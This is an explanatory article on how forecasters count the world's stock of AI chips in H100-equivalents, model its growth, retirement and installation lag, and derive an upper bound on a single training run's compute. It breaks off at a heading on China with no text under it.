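# How the world's stock of AI chips grows, and how large a training run it allows

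## What does the calculation try to find out, and what goes into it?

Companies train large AI models on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models need. The largest possible training run depends on how many of these chips exist, how fast they are, and what share of them one company can use for one run. Forecasters estimate this limit by starting from the world's supply of chips and working down to a single run. The result, called the training bound, is a number of arithmetic operations.

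### Chips, training runs and two units

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of numbers (its parameters) that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, a computer passes a piece of data forward through the network, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and adjusts them all slightly, repeating this across all the training data. A training run is this whole process for one model.

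Almost all of the work in a training run is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains that most of these operations can happen at the same time, and that AI chips are far better at this parallel work than ordinary processors. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and it has become the chip against which others in the field are compared. It has 528 "Tensor Cores", which according to NVIDIA (2022) specialise in multiplying matrices and adding up the results.

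A single multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because manufacturers write "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second. Large numbers are written in shorthand, so 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

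The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the size of a training run. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a common type of language model, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data took about 7.5e22 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on an older Nvidia chip. Assuming the chips had a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieved half of it, the total is about 1e23 FLOP. The training bound applies this second method to the whole world's chips instead of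 one company's.

### Number formats

How fast a chip runs depends on how many bits represent each number. According to *Machine Learning Hardware*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computing, and developers have been moving to fewer bits. NVIDIA says that going from 16 bits to 8 on the H100 halves the storage and doubles the speed. The chip's peak is about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and about 2e15 at 8.

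NVIDIA's current data sheet for the H100 lists speeds twice as high as those figures, at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8. Both assume "sparsity", a feature that speeds up calculations when a network has zeros in a regular pattern. Without it the speeds are half those listed, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes, which gives 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic. Because 1,979 trillion is both the 8-bit speed without sparsity and the 16-bit speed with it, it is easy to be wrong by a factor of two. The peak speeds below are for dense arithmetic.

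For the same reason, a total in FLOP is a poor measure of hardware without the number format. A run of 1e26 operations at 8 bits needs about half the chip time of the same run at 16 bits. Regulators ignore this difference. The European Commission, for example, counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore use its existing chips for a run that the law counts as nearly twice as large.

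### The H100-equivalent

The AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei differ in speed, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than units. A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed divided by that of an H100 in the same number format. For example, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the TPUv7's peak speed as 4,614 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The H100's is 1,979 trillion, so the TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, and a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

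The conversion comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated chip deliveries. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit speeds because it understands that the major developers now widely use 8-bit formats. Dean calculates the unit differently, multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits, which for an H100 gives the same result at 8 or 16 bits. In most cases the choice between 8 and 16 bits hardly matters, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. For example, the TPUv7 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in both formats.

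One exception is Google's previous chip, the v6e, which reaches 918 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. Google Cloud's table lists no higher speed at 8 bits, so on those figures alone the chip is worth 0.93 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.46 at 8 bits. Epoch AI also accepts 8-bit integer speeds, which may narrow such a gap. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so chips with equal ratings can differ in memory and in the links between them. Epoch AI calls its measure an imperfect proxy for performance in use.

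### Stock and flow

The stock of AI chips is the total computing capacity of all AI chips delivered up to a date, minus any retired. The flow is the capacity of the chips delivered in one period, such as a quarter or a year. Next year's stock is therefore this year's stock plus the capacity delivered during the year, minus the capacity retired. Both are measured by computing capacity rather than by number of chips, so a new chip adds more than an old one did. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate put the stock above 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

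A training run can use chips from the existing stock, including ones that are two years old, while chip companies' quarterly results cover only new sales.

Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached the buyer and are ready to install, and notes that they may need more time before they are online in a data centre. Only the operating stock, meaning chips that are installed and running, can train a model today.

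### From the world's chips to one run

The whole calculation is a single product:

*training bound (FLOP) = operating stock (H100e) × peak speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) × developer share × run share × utilisation × run length (seconds)*

- The operating stock is the capacity, in H100e, of all the AI chips in the world that are installed and running.
- The peak speed of one H100 turns that capacity into operations per second, in the number format that the run uses.
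- The developer share is the fraction of the operating stock that one AI developer can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them.
- The run share is the fraction of the developer's capacity that goes to one training run while the run lasts.
- Utilisation is the useful arithmetic that the run performs, as a fraction of what its chips could do at peak speed.
- Run length is the calendar time for which the run occupies its chips.

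Multiplying the operating stock by the two shares gives the number of H100e used for the run. The formula is then the European Commission's hardware method, with this number in place of the number of chips.

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the second half of the chain. Epoch AI reported in August 2024 that the run used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, in a 16-bit format, and took a total of 4e25 FLOP. Running constantly at their peak speed of 1e15 FLOP/s each, the chips would have performed about 1e26 operations in those 72 days (6.2 million seconds), so the run's utilisation was around 40%.

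Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 1 million H100e are running worldwide, that one developer can use 20% of them, and that it gives half of its capacity to one run. The run then has 100,000 H100e, with a combined peak of 1e20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP, or about 7e26 at 8 bits. Because the calculation multiplies these factors, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. If the developer's true share were 10%, the bound would be half as large. If three factors were each too high by a factor of two, the bound would be eight times too large.

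### What counts as one run

The formula assumes that a run has a clear beginning and end, which is less true than it used to be. A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of data to build its general abilities. Further training follows, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, warn that continuous and multi-stage training is making the notion of a discrete run "increasingly ambiguous". They cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the computing for its R1 model in the stages after pretraining, which a figure for pretraining alone would leave out.

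The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's life, and its total also includes some computing outside training itself. For example, if a developer uses a model to write training data and keeps that data private, the computing used to write it counts, even for samples the developer discards. The Commission does not require developers to count failed experiments, safety evaluations, or the training of a parent model from which the new one was distilled, meaning that the new model learned from the parent's outputs.

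Here, a run means all the training of one released model, except where a source uses a different definition. If the stages of a run use different numbers of chips or different utilisation, the formula applies to each stage separately and the results are added. When two released models share the same pretraining, each model's total includes all of it, so adding the totals of different models does not give the amount of computing the developer used.

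### Why anyone makes the calculation

One use of the calculation is to test whether a trend can continue. Developers had been enlarging their training runs about fourfold a year when Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether that pace could physically last until 2030. It worked backwards from the size of the run to the number of chips needed. On trend, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2e29 FLOP and occupy almost 20 million H100e. If a single developer can secure at most about a fifth of the chips, the world has to produce nearly 100 million H100e for that run to be possible. If factories had been unable to come near that number, the trend would have had to slow, however much developers were willing to spend.

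Forecasters of AI progress also need the result. Dean's April 2025 estimate supplied the computing figures for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. Dean multiplied the growth in the world's stock of AI chips (2.25 times a year) by the growth in the leading company's share of it (1.5 times a year) to estimate that the company's computing power would grow about 3.4 times a year.

Some laws also use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and California's law defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations. Erben and colleagues defend such thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and an outsider can check it against the hardware. But they thought 1e25 would catch too many models and recommended 1e26. They also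 suggested that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters, since their owners are the most likely to cross the threshold. The chain gives regulators a rough idea of how many developers have the hardware to pass a given threshold, and when others will.

In all three uses, the result is an upper limit on what is possible, not a prediction of what developers will do. Epoch AI noted that whether anyone trains at that scale depends on a willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Chips are only one of the four constraints it examined, along with electric power, training data and the unavoidable delays within the computation, and it expected power to limit training first. The upper limit also depends on the forecaster's assumptions about a developer's share of the chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI assumed that one developer would hold between 10% and 40% of the chips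 and that a run would last two to nine months. A developer with a larger share or a longer run could exceed a limit calculated from those assumptions.

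## How does the stock grow when each year brings more chips and faster ones?

The stock of AI chips can grow much faster or slower than sales, sometimes for several years. The gap between the two growth rates depends on how quickly sales have been growing, how long owners keep their chips, and how long new chips sit unused after sale.

### The stock equation

Take all the chips that manufacturers deliver in year *k*. Let *n(k)* be their number and *s(k)* their average speed in H100e. Their combined capacity is that year's flow, *F(k) = n(k) × s(k)*. As these chips age, a shrinking fraction *f* of their capacity remains in service. The stock at the end of year *t* is the sum over every year up to that one:

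*S(t) = Σ n(k) × s(k) × f(t − k)*

If no chip ever retired, *f* would equal 1 at every age, and the stock would be the running total of everything sold.

Suppose the number of chips added each year grows by a factor *a* annually, and their average speed by a factor *b*. The flow is the number of new chips times their average speed, so it grows by a factor *G = ab* each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the speed per chip have each grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so total speed has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Those figures describe the largest individual systems, not the world's stock, but the arithmetic is the same.

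The same multiplication works over shorter periods. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total capacity shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.65), which Epoch AI attributes to a shift towards more powerful TPU models. The stock equation uses only the product *ab*, but forecasters estimate the two factors separately because *a* depends mostly on factories and *b* on chip design.

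### Steady growth

Suppose first that *G* never changes and no chip retires. Going back from the latest year, the flows are *F*, *F/G*, *F/G²* and so on. This is a geometric series, and its sum is

*S = F × (1 + 1/G + 1/G² + …) = F × G/(G − 1)*

The stock is therefore a fixed multiple of the latest year's flow, so it grows by the same factor *G*. The stock is 1.67 times the latest flow at *G* = 2.5 and three times at *G* = 1.5.

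Rearranging the formula gives the share of the stock that is less than a year old as *(G − 1)/G*, which is 60% at *G* = 2.5 and 33% at *G* = 1.5. The share older than *n* years is *G⁻ⁿ*, since those chips were the whole stock *n* years ago. The full breakdown by age follows.

| Age of chips | Share of stock at *G* = 2.5 | Share of stock at *G* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 60.0% | 33.3% |
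| 1 to 2 years | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| 2 to 3 years | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| 3 to 4 years | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Over 4 years | 2.6% | 19.8% |

Half of the capacity is therefore younger than the stock's doubling time, which is about nine months at *G* = 2.5 and about 20 months at *G* = 1.5. This is why a sales record can start quite late without missing much. Epoch AI has data only from 2022 onwards, and for some manufacturers only from 2024, but points out that the last two years of shipments would form a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. In the model they form 84% of it at *G* = 2.5, though only 56% at *G* = 1.5.

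A newly made chip can have a design that is a few years old. An older Epoch AI estimate has the total computing power of Nvidia chips alone growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019. At that rate, half of the capacity is less than ten months old. Yet Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips takes around four years from its introduction to fall below half of the total. This is possible because Nvidia keeps selling a generation for years. It began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and was still selling chips of that generation in late 2025.

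### When the flow changes speed

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The table below applies similar rates to a hypothetical industry that starts with no chips and sells 1 unit of capacity in its first year.

| Year | Flow | Growth of flow | Stock | Growth of stock | Latest year's share of stock |
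|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× | 86% |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× | 68% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× | 63% |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5× | 153.25 | 2.6× | 61% |

The growth of the flow drops to 2.5 times in year 3 and stays there. The stock still grows 3.1 times that year and 2.7 times the next, because most of the capacity is new and each year's sales are large compared with what was there before. Without retirement, the rule is

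*growth of the stock = 1 + growth of the flow × last year's share of the stock*

where last year's share means the part of the stock, as it stood at the end of last year, that manufacturers had delivered during that year. In year 3 this gives 1 + 2.5 × 0.86 = 3.1. As the share settles towards 60%, the growth of the stock settles towards 2.5 times. Close to the steady state, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of *G* each year. The stock therefore adjusts quickly when growth is fast, closing more than half of the gap in a year at *G* = 2.5. At *G* = 1.5 it closes only a third.

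When sales surge, the stock grows more slowly than the flow. If the flow had been growing 2.5 times a year for a long time and then grew sixfold in one year, the stock would grow by 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6 times. Someone watching only the stock would underestimate the surge while it was happening and would be slow to notice when it ended.

Confusing the growth rate of the flow with that of the stock can lead to large errors. Suppose a forecaster at the end of year 4 wants to estimate the stock two years later. If the flow keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will be about 388. Extending the stock's average growth since year 1, 3.9 times a year, gives about 907, which is 2.3 times too high. Extending only the most recent year's growth of 2.7 times gives 435, which is still 12% too high. The safe procedure is to project the flow and add it to the existing stock.

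Epoch AI reports that the "total available computing capacity" of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. This is the growth rate of the flow, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the capacity sold in each quarter, though the wording suggests the stock. The running total of the same sales grew from about 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to around 20 million at the end of 2025, or about 4.1 times a year.

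The rule for the growth of the stock can also be checked against these estimates. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 5.31 million H100e for 2024 and 6.88 million for all chips sold by the end of that year, so chips sold in 2024 made up 77% of the stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that 2.7 times as much capacity was added in 2025 as in 2024. By the rule, the stock should have grown to 1 + 2.7 × 0.77 = 3.1 times its size in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it tripled. Both numbers come from the same sales estimates, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the estimates are right.

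The growth figures for the early years are less reliable, because a running total that starts in 2022 leaves out every chip sold before then. In Epoch AI's older series, Nvidia's chips had a combined speed of about 3.3e20 FLOP/s at the end of 2021. Dividing by the 16-bit speed of an H100 gives roughly 0.3 million H100e, about as much as the recorded flow for all of 2022. The two series are not strictly comparable, but adding 0.3 million to each year's total lowers the stock's growth in 2023 from 5.6 times to about 3.2 times, while the figure for 2025 hardly changes. Leaving out the earlier chips therefore also overstates average growth over the whole period.

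### When the flow stops growing

If manufacturers deliver the same capacity every year, the stock rises by a constant amount and its growth rate falls. Suppose the flow in the invented industry stays at 37.5 after year 4. The stock then rises from 59.5 to 97, 134.5 and 172, growing by factors of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3. Anyone who needs a fixed multiple of the previous year's computing will run short even though deliveries have not fallen.

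Because chips retire, this slow rise eventually stops. If each chip serves for exactly four years, the stock reaches 96, then 127.5, then 150, and stays there. After that, each new chip only replaces a retired one. In general, if deliveries are constant, the stock levels off at *L* years' deliveries, where *L* is the chips' working life. With a life of six years, the same factories would support a stock of 225.

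A freeze in spending would slow the stock's growth less than a freeze in the flow, because chips would keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30% a year, so with flat spending *G* would be about 1.3. Starting again from year 4, the flow would rise to 48.75, 63.4 and 82.4 over the next three years. The stock would grow by factors of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5 in those years, and the yearly factor would then fall towards 1.3. This supports Epoch AI's remark that the stock could keep growing for years with flat capital spending. The growth would be much slower than developers have been used to.

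### Retirement and the life of a chip

If the flow grows steadily and owners remove each chip after *L* years, they remove exactly the part of the stock that is older than *L* years. As shown above, that part is *G⁻ᴸ*. The growth rate of the stock stays the same, because the loss is a constant fraction. How large the fraction is depends heavily on growth:

| Working life | Stock lost at *G* = 2.5 | Stock lost at *G* = 1.5 | Stock lost at *G* = 1.3 |
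|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.4% | 30% | 46% |
| 4 years | 2.6% | 20% | 35% |
| 6 years | 0.4% | 9% | 21% |

The table covers chip lives of three to six years because Epoch AI considers that the likely range for a typical chip. Its sales estimates leave out retirement because computing capacity grows far faster than it wears out. This is safe for the 2025 stock, since chips sold in 2022 made up about 0.28 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and retiring all of them would remove only 1.4%. The loss is smaller than the 6.4% in the table because sales had been growing faster than 2.5 times a year. But leaving out retirement would cause a serious error if growth slowed to 1.5 times a year and stayed there. A chip life of three years instead of six would then reduce the stock by about a fifth of the total.

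Some chips fail early, and a constant failure rate needs a different formula. If a fraction *q* of the remaining capacity fails each year and nobody repairs or replaces it, the stock is *(G − 1)/(G − 1 + q)* times what it would be without failures. A hypothetical failure rate of 10% a year would remove about 6% of the stock at *G* = 2.5 and 17% at *G* = 1.5. If deliveries were constant, the stock would level off at ten years' deliveries under the same failure rate. The rate *q* includes only permanent losses. When a fault interrupts a training run and a technician then puts the chip back to work, the interruption lowers the run's utilisation but doesn't reduce the stock.

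There is little direct evidence on these losses. Epoch AI's sales database doesn't include a failure rate, and the lifespan of three to six years is a working assumption. In the older series on Nvidia, the capacity of the Volta generation, which first appears in 2017, falls from a peak of about 1.1e20 FLOP/s to 8.1e19 in the second half of 2023. That would mean about three quarters of these chips' capacity was still in use about six years after the first ones appeared. The missing quarter was only about 2% of Nvidia's total at the end of 2023. But the series is an estimate, not a count of working machines, so it is weak evidence of when owners stop using their chips.

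Epoch AI calls the exact lifetime "a matter of controversy" but considers it likely that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Part of the difficulty is that a chip can stop being worth running while it still works. The case for retiring chips early rests largely on electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw, including a chip's share of its server, at about 810 watts for Nvidia's A100, the flagship before the H100, and about 1,830 watts for a GB200, from the generation after the H100. The GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and the A100 as only about 0.32, so the A100 needs about 2,600 watts per H100e and the GB200 about 720. A company that cannot get more electricity could install roughly 3.6 times as much capacity by replacing A100s with GB200s that draw the same total power. On this argument, a power shortage leads companies to retire old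 chips sooner.

Demand for computing has the opposite effect. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described rising rental prices for H100s in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He explained that many customers had taken chips from 2023 and 2024 on short contracts, and that as these expired the capacity went to whoever would pay most. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year.

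Rising rents are good evidence that owners had no reason to scrap three-year-old chips in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about a chip's fifth or sixth year, because rents depend on how scarce computing is as well as on the chip's condition. Patel also said that the vast majority of OpenAI's computing was on five-year deals, which gives the owners a reason to keep those chips running for at least that long. If demand fell, though, chips outside such contracts could suddenly become unprofitable, and owners would retire many of them at once. That would be a problem for the model, because sales would probably be slowing at the same time, and retirement matters most when growth is slow.

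### From sale to operation

If a newly sold chip takes *d* years to start work, the chips running today are those sold at least *d* years ago. When the sold stock grows steadily by a factor of *G* each year, the operating stock is the sold stock multiplied by *G⁻ᵈ*. At *G* = 2.5, a delay of one quarter leaves 80% of the sold stock in operation, and a delay of two quarters leaves 63%. At *G* = 1.5, the figures are 90% and 82%. With slower growth, a given delay keeps a smaller share of the stock idle, because fewer of the chips are new.

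Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. It based the second figure on the total sold by the end of September, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, rather than on a count of running chips. The operating share of 80% matches what the formula gives for a one-quarter lag at *G* = 2.5, but this confirms only that total sales were growing at about that rate. With a lag of two quarters, Epoch AI's estimate of the operating stock falls by 25%, to about 12 million.

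The main direct evidence on the lag comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it disclosed that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Nvidia may record a sale before the hardware reaches CoreWeave, for example when it sells chips to a manufacturer that builds them into servers, so estimates based on Nvidia's revenue need to include this extra time. In its September 2026 model of the computing that AI developers use, Epoch AI allows for a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter. At *G* = 2.5, a lag in this range means that between 63% and 89% of the sold stock is in operation, or roughly 13 to 18 million of the 20 million H100e.

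The lag also affects which chips are running. Nvidia started selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024. If the lag is long, data centres would still have been filling up with older chips during much of 2025. This matters when a forecaster has to infer a developer's chips from only its electricity use, as Epoch AI does for OpenAI. In Epoch's model, uncertainty about the lag alone moves the estimated H100e per unit of power between 0.83 and 1.16 times the central value.

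The delay before chips are operating is longer after capital spending than after chip sales. Patel discussed a forecast of $600 billion for one year's capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Part of that money pays for chips that begin operating the same year, but he said that a large part of Google's share went on deposits for turbines needed in 2028 and 2029, and another part on building data centres for 2027. Companies had likewise paid for some of the current year's capacity the year before. Dividing a year's capital spending by the cost of a data centre therefore overstates the capacity that will come online that year, at least while spending is rising.

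A constant lag makes the operating stock smaller without changing its growth rate, but a changing lag does affect growth. Suppose the sold stock grows 2.5 times in a year while the lag lengthens from one quarter to two, perhaps because data centres are waiting for power. The operating stock then grows only 2.0 times. If the lag shortens from two quarters to one instead, the operating stock grows 3.1 times. Neither change would show up in the chip companies' sales. Neither can continue for long, because the lag cannot fall below zero and buyers are unlikely to keep ordering chips they cannot switch on.

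The faster the industry grows, the more the installation lag matters compared with retirement. At *G* = 2.5, a lag of half a quarter to two quarters removes between 11% and 37% of the sold stock, while retirement after three to six years removes at most about 6%. At *G* = 1.5, the lag removes between 5% and 18%, and retirement between 9% and 30%. A forecaster looking one or two years ahead can therefore almost ignore retirement, but needs to know how quickly data centres install their chips. If growth slows in the 2030s, the working life of a chip becomes the more important unknown.

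## How much AI computing power exists now, and how is it counted?

No official count of the world's AI chips exists, and most chip companies don't publish how many they ship. Forecasters rely on outside estimates, mainly Epoch AI's sales database, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. The figure of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 comes from this database. Epoch AI uses a different method for each company because each discloses different information.

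### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter. It starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and subtracts sales of networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect chips. It then removes between 1% and 5% for software and rented computing. The remainder is roughly what customers paid for chips and the servers around them. Epoch AI divides this sum among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors each quarter, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips. Finally, it converts these numbers to H100e.

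The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is a simple example of how to estimate chip numbers from revenue. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware and services was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Subtracting about 3% for software and cloud services leaves roughly $99 billion, and the H20 brought in about 13% of that, or $12.9 billion. At an average price of $12,200, this comes to a little under 1.1 million chips. Reuters reported a similar analyst estimate of about 1 million H20s in 2024. Because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, these chips add only 0.16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) to the stock.

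Price is the hardest input to estimate. Reported prices for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Some are for the chip alone and others are for its share of a complete server. According to one cost breakdown, an eight-chip server sells for about 38% more than the chips inside it. Nvidia assembles only some of these servers itself, so its average revenue per chip falls between the chip-only price and the per-chip server price. Epoch AI estimates $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023, $22,000 to $30,000 for one in 2025, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the newer GB200. If the price estimate is 10% too high, the estimated number of chips will be about 9% too low.

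Nvidia's own statements provide a check on Epoch AI's model. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the later Blackwell chips, not counting China. The corresponding figures in Epoch AI's model are 4.3 million and 2.5 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, which is 7% lower.

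The match for Hopper is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices partly to fit what Huang had said. Huang also put Hopper's revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's own split of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, too many to round down to 4 million. Blackwell is the better test, and there the model falls 15% short. Epoch AI thinks it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell's prices too high.

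Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another check, which doesn't use prices. Epoch calculates how many components its chip counts would have required and compares the result with industry estimates of how much suppliers could provide.

### The other designers

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, so Epoch AI starts its TPU count from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Custom AI chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of it. Since nobody publishes the price of a TPU, Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly. The latest TPU in the model, the v7, costs about $5,000 to make and sells to Google for about $12,000.

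Epoch AI thinks the margin is around 60% of the price, but could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. The price is twice the production cost at a 50% margin and almost three times at 65%, so the same revenue implies 43% more chips at the lower margin. The split between TPU versions is also uncertain, because it is based largely on conversations with industry experts.

AMD reports its revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, as data-centre revenue. It did disclose that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, which gives Epoch AI a basis for its estimate for that year. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI can only put AI chips' share of the division's revenue at between 25% and 40%, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. It then divides AI chip revenue by estimated prices to estimate how many chips AMD sold, as it does for Nvidia.

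In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and said it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. It based the estimate on satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements about them, and assumptions about how many chips Amazon had elsewhere. In February Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number. A later version of the data-centre calculation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes Amazon's number. Because a Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed, the correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or 4% of the world total. Epoch AI still leaves out the Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025.

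For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, the brokerage Bernstein at 700,000 and SemiAnalysis at about 805,000. Epoch AI uses about 800,000, giving more weight to SemiAnalysis because its figures are far more detailed, and converts them to 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow to reflect the disagreement, since Bernstein's numbers, converted in the same way, give about 390,000 H100e. Cambricon's annual report implies much smaller sales of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to less than 30,000 H100e.

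Epoch AI describes its Nvidia figures as the most reliable and its Amazon figures as the least. But Amazon has published a count of its main chip, so the Huawei figures now look less reliable than the Amazon ones.

### The total and its margin of error

The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's table of late January 2026 add up to about 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That table still has the old figure for Amazon, and its Nvidia and Google estimates stop about a month into the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip companies by computing capacity shipped, has figures for the full quarter, which total 4.5 million H100e. Substituting those figures and Amazon's own chip count raises the overall total to 20.5 million H100e, in line with Epoch AI's rounded figure.

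| Designer | Sold by the end of 2025 (million H100e) | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 66% | Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 3.8 | 18% | Broadcom's revenue and estimated costs |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | AMD's partial disclosures and estimated prices |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 6% | Amazon's chip count |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% | Outside analysts |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | under 1% | Cambricon's annual report |

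Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered less. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed chips could perform 3.9e21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 4 million H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e. The later total includes four more chip designers, so the increase from 4 to 15 million can't be read as a growth rate.

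The 4 million figure is a useful check on the newer database. Epoch AI estimated the mix of chips from a list of known computing clusters, which covered about 20% of Nvidia's sales, then scaled the result up to match Nvidia's revenue. The newer database has 4.7 million H100e of Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2024, including 0.5 million H100e of Blackwells that had not yet appeared in the older data. Without the Blackwells, the newer figure is 4.2 million, compared with 3.9 million for the older one. Both estimates depend on Nvidia's revenue, so they would share any error in it, but they divide that revenue among chip models differently.

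Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most chips and quarters, typically extending a factor of about 1.5 either way from the central estimate. The largest entries have narrower intervals. For the third quarter of 2025, the estimate for Nvidia's B300 is 1.37 million H100e (interval 1.16 to 1.61 million), while the estimate for Google's newer TPUv7 is 0.12 million (0.06 to 0.18 million). The world total would rise by about 11% if every Nvidia estimate were too low by 17%, and by 9% if every Google estimate were too low by a factor of 1.5. Errors that differ from quarter to quarter would partly cancel, but a wrong price or profit margin affects many quarters at once.

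The database also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi AI chip, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, which sell smaller numbers. Epoch AI thinks these together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI also excludes gaming processors, though some people use them for AI. However, the total includes retired chips and chips still waiting to be installed.

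### Two estimates for China

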